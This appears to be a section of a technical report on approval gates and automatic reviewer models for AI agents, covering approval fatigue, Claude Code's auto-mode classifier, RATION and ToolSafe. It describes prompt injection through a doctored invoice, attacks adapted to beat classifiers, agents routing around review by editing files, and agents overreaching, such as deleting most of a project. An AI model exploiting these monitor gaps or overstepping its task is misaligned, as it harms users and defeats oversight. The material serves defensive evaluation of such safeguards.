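### Independent studies of approval fatigue

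Researchers have long found similar problems with security warnings. Hossain and colleagues summarize three earlier studies. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people tend to accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that the effectiveness of browser warnings depended strongly on their design, which suggests that people do not ignore every warning.

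Recent surveys suggest that many users also fail to read agents' permission requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. One-third said they had become less careful over time. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

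Such self-reports may be too favourable. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied how 12 people used AI in everyday work. Participants could describe times they had overseen an agent less closely, but might not recognize a lapse as it happened.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 participants use compromised agents that, for example, ranked job applicants according to a hidden note in a CV. Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning and was later asked whether anything had seemed unusual. The share who answered "yes" or "unsure" was 8.6% with a single notice at the start, 20.0% with a reminder beside each answer, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious. The last two figures are hard to compare because Li and colleagues give two different sets of group sizes. They also did not measure whether participants would have approved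 a particular call.

People did better in a study with no connection to an agent vendor. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

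Some of the approvals in Yan's study may have been deliberate. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had asked for but many travellers might welcome. Only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Participants evidently considered the consequences, at least in a short session of 18 prompts.

The difference between 59.6% in Yan's study and 13.6% in Anthropic's probably has several causes. Yan's participants had no other work to do, and more than a third of the requests were excessive. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task, and the dangerous command appeared once among many ordinary ones. Attacks on a real office assistant are also rare, so the clerk's situation is more like that of Anthropic's testers.

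In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks on their own and supervised an agent on eight more. According to Hossain and colleagues, this line of work shows that supervising an agent helps people avoid manipulative interfaces but narrows their attention and increases mental effort.

### Required approval and actual detection

An approval gate sets the CVSS user interaction metric to Required, even if the person approves everything. If the assistant works through the inbox on its own, this lowers the exploitability score of the invoice attack from 3.89 to 2.84.

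The number of attacks that get through depends on the detection rate, *d*. Out of *N* attacks, the reviewer stops *d* × *N* on average. If the attacker makes *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − *d*ⁿ. The table applies the rates from the studies to fraudulent payments:

| Detection rate | Source of the rate | Stopped out of 100 | Chance that at least one of five succeeds | Exploitability |
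|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 5 | Over 99.9% | 2.84 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic, all testers | 14 | Over 99.9% | 2.84 |
| 45.0% | Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45 | 98% | 2.84 |
| 59.6% | Yan, approval of every action | 60 | 92% | 2.84 |
| 75.8% | Hossain and colleagues, best screen | 76 | 75% | 2.84 |
| 99% | Hypothetical | 99 | 5% | 2.84 |

At €2,400 per invoice, 100 attempts would cost the company about €207,000 if the detection rate were 13.6%, and about €58,000 if it were 75.8%. These figures are illustrative, because none of the studies tested fraudulent invoices. Repeated attempts are also unlikely to be independent, because a clerk who catches one false account number will probably check the next invoice more carefully.

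The scoring assumption is therefore correct about what the attacker needs, but it is little help in estimating how much protection the gate gives. A company could measure its detection rate by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a fraudulent request and recording whether the reviewer approves it. A reliable figure would require many such tests, which would take some of the reviewers' time.

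### Asking about fewer calls

The most obvious remedy is to require approval only for calls that are irreversible or could do serious harm. The office assistant could read mail and look up suppliers freely but would need approval for a payment outside the usual rules. Salerno and colleagues found some support for this approach, since 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests.

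Hossain and colleagues also recommend letting software make the decisions it can. In a test without human reviewers, their monitor compared each proposed action with the user's restrictions and the history of the data. For an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, it cut runs with a harmful effect from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed ordinary tasks fell from 104 to 100. They suggest sending a person only the cases where the monitor lacks evidence, with the missing facts clearly marked.

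However, fewer prompts do not always lead to better decisions. In another condition of Yan's study, a model approved 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 excessive ones. Participants blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, a slightly smaller share than those who had to approve everything. Participants took an average of only two minutes over these decisions, so the study could not show any benefit from avoiding fatigue over a day's work.

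Yan also let 35 participants write rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each category they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent tried to act. They then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who were asked about every action. Overall, the rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than asking about every action.

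Yan's result shows that a company can't assume a permission menu will settle difficult cases in advance. It does not prove that writing rules makes people careless, because the rules determined which requests each person saw, and Yan recruited some of this group later to even out the numbers.

Letting users grant narrow permissions may work better than asking every time or never asking. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that lets users approve calls within limits, such as email to one company's addresses. Users granted such permissions 3.5 times as often with this system as with ordinary prompts. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a settled preference, so the software should not derive these permissions from past clicks alone.

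### Approving a plan

Another remedy is to ask for approval of a whole plan. For the clerk's request, the plan might be:

1. Find the printing firm's latest invoice.
2. Look up the firm's account in the supplier register.
3. Pay the invoice total to the registered account.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to engage more with a plan, perhaps because it describes the work in terms they understand. But they may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to security, such as its choice of library, so the 39% does not show that people detect more attacks when reviewing plans. Anthropic has not published a test with dangerous steps hidden in plans.

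The assistant should write the plan before it opens any mail, because a plan written afterwards may already include the attacker's account. The software must also hold the assistant to the approved plan, as CaMeL does by running a fixed program. Otherwise the clerk could approve payment to the registered account, and the assistant could still pay a different one after reading the invoice.

Long tasks may need more than one approval. Salerno and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues found that 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end. Earlier checkpoints also matter for security, because the assistant may already have made a payment by the end of the task.

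### RATION's risk thresholds

A gate can also require human approval only when an agent behaves unusually for its task. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Perplexity and Purdue University that could trigger such approval requests. Before each task, a model extracts explicit limits from the user's request, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum amount, and assigns the request to a category of similar past tasks.

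RATION uses the history of that category to derive a list of tools and three thresholds. The thresholds cover the total number of calls, the number of calls that change something or contact a third party, and the amount of text the model processes. Each is set at the 95th percentile of harmless past runs. RATION blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses an unlisted tool. If a call would exceed a threshold, RATION holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and then raises that threshold by 50%.

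| Benchmark | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, RATION | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

The explicit limits accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. On AgentDyn, they cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the tool list lowered the rate to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds lowered it to 1.4%. On DTap's telecom tasks, the thresholds did not reduce attack success at all. Up to 15.7% of attacks optimized against RATION succeeded on those tasks, mostly by altering tool descriptions. Restoring the trusted descriptions cut this to 1.2%.

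Du and colleagues suggest that an interactive system could ask the user about a call that breaks the policy, but no people took part in their tests, so they did not measure how users would respond. Each threshold is set so that about 5% of ordinary tasks would exceed it. Together, the three thresholds would interrupt roughly 5% to 15% of ordinary tasks at least once, far fewer than if the system asked about every call.

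RATION would probably not require approval for the altered invoice, because the clerk's request includes no account number from which to derive a limit, and a single payment involves the same amount of activity whichever account receives it. The gate would need another trigger for this attack, such as an account number that came from an email.

### Delayed and reversible actions

If the software can undo an action, a person can review it afterwards. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files. After each command, the agent can inspect what changed and return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes together and accepts or discards them; the agent cannot accept them itself.

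YoloFS shows the user which files a script created, changed or deleted, so the user doesn't have to guess from the script's name what it will do. The agent still needs the user's approval before it reads a sensitive file, because nobody can undo the disclosure of a password.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agent thought the changes were consistent with the task, so the user had to catch them in the final review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and needed fewer responses from the user.

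A payment system can offer a similar delay. The assistant could prepare payments during the day, and the clerk could review them in one list before the company sends them to the bank at five o'clock. Unfamiliar accounts are easier to spot if the software puts them at the top. The delay only helps if the clerk reviews the list, and the company may be unable to recover the money after five o'clock.

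### Staffing, delay and abandoned gates

Careful approval takes staff time. Suppose the office assistant handles 150 invoices a day, and each decision takes 33 seconds, the median time with the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Approving every payment would take about 83 minutes a day. If the clerk also had to approve the mail search and the supplier lookup for each invoice, the total would exceed four hours. A short description would halve the time per decision but cause more mistakes.

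The agent usually waits much longer for approval than the reviewer spends reading the request. If the reviewer checks the queue once an hour, the average wait is half an hour, and a job that starts in the evening may stall until morning. Someone also has to cover for the reviewer during holidays and illness. These demands explain why Nagaraja and Bahsi assign approval gates their highest cost level.

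Users often remove the gate to avoid the interruptions. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. If a quarter of dangerous commands occur in sessions without prompts, and people block 13.6% of the rest, the gate stops only about 10% overall. The true figure could be higher if people skip prompts mainly for safe work.

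Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that automatic approval contributed to the misuse in 80 of them, and uninformative prompts in 31. One user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its delete protection so that it could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. These reports cannot be used to estimate how common such accidents are, because people seldom report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

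## Automatic reviewers in place of human approval

An automatic reviewer is a second model that judges a proposed call before it runs. Like a human approver, it handles calls that no fixed rule can settle, but it can review hundreds without tiring. It is still a language model, so it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

### What the reviewer receives and returns

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, define the reviewer's task as a function:

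**R(call, history, request, tools) → safe, controversial or unsafe**

The history contains the agent's earlier calls and their results. The reviewer, TS-Guard, writes a short analysis and then judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack by a third party, and whether the call is safe. Based on the verdict, the software around the reviewer can run the call, return the reason for a refusal to the agent, end the task, or ask a person.

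A designer also has to choose what the reviewer reads. If TS-Guard reads the doctored invoice, it can link the planted line to the payment, but the planted line can also influence TS-Guard. Claude Code's auto mode avoids this risk by withholding tool results from the reviewer.

### Which calls auto mode reviews

Anthropic sorts calls into three tiers, and only the third reaches the reviewer, which it calls a classifier:

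| Tier | Calls | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and calls the user has always allowed | Run without review |
| 2 | Writing and editing files inside the project | Run without review |
| 3 | Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new subagents, file operations outside the project | Go to the classifier |

Project edits skip review because developers can inspect and reverse them with version control. Auto mode suspends any user permission broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as permission to run all Python commands, because otherwise the commands most capable of causing damage would never reach the classifier. Anthropic admits that its list of such permissions is bound to be incomplete.

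A separate filter scans tool results, such as web pages and file contents, before they enter the agent's context. If a result looks like a prompt injection, the filter still passes it to the agent but adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request.

### Two stages and a fallback

In simplified form, the review works like this:

```
review(call, session):
    if skips_review(call):
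        return RUN

    text = session.user_messages + session.tool_calls + call
    if fast_check(text) == ALLOW:        # one-word answer
        return RUN
    if careful_check(text) == ALLOW:     # reasons before answering
        return RUN

    session.count_block()
    if session.blocks_in_a_row >= 3 or session.total_blocks >= 20:
        return ASK_PERSON
    return REFUSE_WITH_REASON
```

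The fast check has instructions to block when in doubt. On its own, it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls in Anthropic's tests. The careful check reduced this to 0.4% but raised the share of real overreaching actions that the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%. The careful check can only overturn blocks, so it cannot catch anything the fast check allowed.

Both checks use the same written policy. Under it, the classifier must judge a command by its real effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents. Anything the agent chooses on its own also counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, "Clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a whole batch of them. Users can customize the policy by setting which systems to trust, what to block, and which exceptions to allow.

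After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software brings in a person. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the run instead.

A reviewer can also refer each doubtful call to a person immediately. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype by an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack.

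### What the classifier does not read

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad call. In Ray's tests, a short claim of prior approval made most judges miss more violations, which suggests that the precaution is sensible. Removing the results keeps any instructions planted in them from reaching the classifier.

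Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the explanations and results made it worse at detecting overreach. Given only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

However, the classifier cannot tell where a value came from. For the altered invoice, it would see the clerk's request, the call to look up the supplier and a payment of €2,400 to an account number, but not what the register returned. The attacker's account number and the printing firm's would therefore look equally plausible. If the classifier refused every account number that the clerk had not typed, it would block the real payment too.

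Trusted software can supply the missing fact. Anthropic says it now does this for some coding commands. Its classifier receives the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work. Before an upload, it is also told whether the destination is public. A payment reviewer could similarly receive the registered account number. But if the company always wants the payment's account number to match the registered one, an allowlist can compare them without a model.

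Subagents need extra checks because their instructions come from another agent, and a subagent's classifier would treat those instructions as the user's own. Auto mode reviews the task before handing it over, while the user's original request is still available for comparison. It reviews the subagent's actions again at the end, but a problem found then only adds a warning because the actions have already happened.

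### From preview to default

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Unattended runs, programs built with Anthropic's agent kit, and sessions configured for US health privacy law still started in manual mode.

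Some calls still require a person's approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that auto mode never approves a tool if the user has written an "ask" rule for it. A company could write such a rule for payments and leave routine calls to the classifier.

### Error rates from different tests

Anthropic's tests cover several kinds of action. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of Claude Code on 128 server-maintenance tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or risk was not.

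| Actions tested | Number | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls by Anthropic's employees | 10,000 | 0.4% | – |
| Real overreaching actions by the agent | 52 | – | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | – | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 1,053 | – | 11% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions that changed something | 253 | – | 81.0% |
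| Ji and colleagues, only those the classifier reviewed | 160 | 31.9% | 70.3% |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because false blocks are a share of harmless actions, while misses are a share of dangerous ones. The miss rates also depend on the kind of danger. A command that wipes a disk is dangerous no matter who asks for it, but deleting a branch may be what the user wanted. An average would represent real use only if the tests contained each kind of danger in the same proportions as real work, and nobody knows those proportions.

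The 17% figure comes from actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The test covered only 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, and this test alone doesn't show that the classifier did worse on overreach than on the testers' commands.

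In the later study, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers had blocked 143. Anthropic's comparison of the two implies these totals:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A tester reviewing every command that auto mode allowed would therefore have caught only 6 more. The sample may also be less varied than it looks, because Anthropic does not say how many of the 1,053 commands were distinct.

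Ji and colleagues found much higher miss rates because they deliberately chose unclear cases, and they say their result does not contradict the 17% figure. They also found that 36.8% of the actions in their test were project edits, which auto mode runs without review. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often edited a file to get the same effect, so the classifier never received the action. They ran the test in April, so it does not cover Anthropic's later improvements.

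Because dangerous calls are rare, most blocks can be mistakes even when the false-block rate is low. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous. A classifier that misses 17% of dangerous calls and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones would stop about 8 dangerous calls and 40 harmless ones.

### Tests with attackers

Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch overreach and honest mistakes, so attacks need separate tests. The safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier. In a separate set that Anthropic had never received, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed. It also began to miss about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

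Trajectory Labs, another company that Anthropic hired, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times:

| Agent | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero success rate is weak evidence that the classifier works, because almost every attack on the Claude models failed without it. Their average success rate was 0.09%, or about 2 in 2,160 attempts. The attacks also targeted an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test does not measure how well attacks adapted to the newer models would work.

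Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports a very different result from an outside researcher, Rehberger, whose attacks on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in three or four of five runs, depending on the configuration. Rehberger cautions that such small samples do not give a general success rate. They do show that an attack designed for this agent can work repeatedly, a possibility a company might rule out if every attack in a fixed set had failed.

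Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions involved at least one serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. The classifier may account for only part of the difference. One user whom Vorwerck interviewed leaves auto mode when he works on production systems, where mistakes do the most damage. If others do the same, the manual sessions were riskier from the start. A model also graded the harm, so the comparison depends on how accurately it did so.

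Most of the favourable evidence comes from Anthropic or from companies it paid. The held-out attacks help guard against tuning to the test, but an independent repeat of the 1,053-command study, with the commands published, would be more valuable.

### Shared weaknesses

For a planted instruction to cause harm, the agent has to obey it and the reviewer has to allow the resulting call:

**P(harm) = P(agent obeys) × P(reviewer allows the call, given that the agent obeys)**

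The second factor can be much higher than the reviewer's average miss rate, because the attacks that fool the agent may be the ones most likely to fool the reviewer. In the Codex results, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 137 of 720 attacks without a reviewer and 42 with one, so the reviewer stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This estimate is rough because a refusal can change what the agent does next. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

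At launch, auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could also be the agent's model. Both might then misread the same vague instruction, as in the misses where the classifier saw consent that the user had not given. The reviewer may also be too lenient, since *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) notes that language-model evaluators can favour outputs like their own. Using a different company's model as the reviewer might reduce both problems, but none of these tests compares the two arrangements.

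### Single calls and whole sequences

*ToolSafe* tests reviewers on individual calls, each shown with the history that led to it. Of the calls from AgentDojo, 868 were harmless and 352 were unsafe. GPT-4o caught all the unsafe ones, but its accuracy of 55.74% implies that it also flagged about 540 harmless calls, or 62%. Mou and colleagues found that planted text anywhere in the history led many reviewers to flag unrelated calls. Qwen3Guard, a model built to screen conversations, caught only 1.7% of the unsafe calls, but its accuracy was still 70.57% because most calls were harmless.

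TS-Guard, a model with 7 billion parameters trained for this task, caught 89.49% of the unsafe calls and wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. None of its training data came from AgentDojo. Mou and colleagues then used it to protect an agent based on GPT-4o, with these results on AgentDojo:

| Response to a suspicious call | Reviewer | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
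| No protection | – | 56.16% | 26.87% |
| End the run | GPT-4o mini | 3.02% | 24.47% |
| End the run | TS-Guard | 0.95% | 20.79% |
| Explain the problem to the agent | TS-Guard | 1.16% | 42.78% |

Explaining the problem to the agent doubled the number of completed tasks compared with ending the run, because the agent could ignore the planted instruction and return to its work. The explanation also improved security on another benchmark with a smaller agent, where 7.00% of attacks succeeded when the agent received the full analysis, compared with 26.04% when it received only a safety rating. The attacks came from existing benchmarks, so the results don't measure how well TS-Guard would resist someone trying to fool it.

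*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 reviewers on more than 1,000 longer sequences. The researchers took successful runs by five models and changed one step in each, for example by adding a password to a call that didn't need it. The sequence stops at the changed step, so the reviewer has to detect the problem before the call runs. Because ordinary code makes the change, the researchers know which step is wrong without asking another model.

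General-purpose models consistently did better as reviewers than specialized safety models. Success correlated strongly with skill at handling structured data such as JSON (ρ = 0.79), and hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks. A company choosing a reviewer should therefore test it on tool calls rather than rely on its scores for harmful conversation. Reviewers did better late in a sequence, when they had more of the agent's behaviour to judge. The 12 types of problem include faults such as a missing data type, so the overall results do not measure protection against attackers alone.

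*ATBench* (2026) gives one verdict on each completed run instead. This suits an audit, where a harmful pattern may be visible only across several steps. But the verdict doesn't identify the step that went wrong, so it cannot show whether a reviewer would have stopped the payment in time.

### Delay, cost and blocked work

Each review adds a model call and some delay. Auto mode limits both by running the careful check only on calls that the fast check flags. The two checks receive the same text except for the last instruction, so the second can reuse most of the first's processing. Anthropic describes the effect on cost and delay as small but gives no measurements. Since August, it has not charged Pro, Max and Team subscribers for the classifier.

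In return, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to an article by Vorwerck that Anthropic published. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, contained a refusal, which Vorwerck takes as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false blocks alone could produce such a figure, since at a false-block rate of 0.4% per call, a session of 25 calls has a 9.5% chance of at least one.

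A false block usually just makes the agent retry once. False blocks matter more in an unattended run, which ends after too many refusals. They would also matter more for unclear tasks like those Ji and colleagues used, where the classifier blocked almost a third of the harmless actions it reviewed.

### How replacing the person changes the score

The CVSS user interaction metric covers only human participation, so replacing a human approver with a classifier changes its value from Required back to None. Auto mode can fall back to a person, but the value is still None because calls that the classifier allows never reach that person.

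The table applies FIRST's formula to an assistant that pays invoices without being asked, and adds the results of Anthropic's study for comparison. The study did not include payments.

| Who reviews the call | AC | UI | Exploitability | Base score | Dangerous commands blocked, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Low | None | 3.89 | 7.5 | 0 |
| A person | Low | Required | 2.84 | 6.5 | 143 |
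| A classifier, if complexity stays Low | Low | None | 3.89 | 7.5 | 937 |
| A classifier, if complexity becomes High | High | None | 2.22 | 5.9 | 937 |
| A classifier and then a person | High | Required | 1.62 | 5.3 | 943 |

If attack complexity stays Low, replacing the person with the classifier raises the score from 6.5 to 7.5, even though the classifier blocked more than six times as many commands. If complexity becomes High, the same change lowers the score to 5.9. Whether the classifier appears to make the system safer therefore depends on how the analyst rates attack complexity.

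The argument for rating it High is that an attacker has to get past a check that stops most dangerous calls. But auto mode is now a default defence, and FIRST assumes the attacker knows about it. An attacker can buy the same product and practise until an attack works repeatedly, which Rehberger's results suggest is realistic. The 937 blocked commands don't settle the rating, because nobody had designed them to fool the classifier.

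Low is therefore the safer rating until independent tests show that attackers who adapt to the classifier cannot succeed reliably. A company should report the classifier's measured miss rate beside the score, because a Low rating doesn't reflect the attacks the classifier stops. For payments, an "ask" rule would keep user interaction at Required, but the study suggests the extra person would stop few additional attacks without checking the account number against the register.
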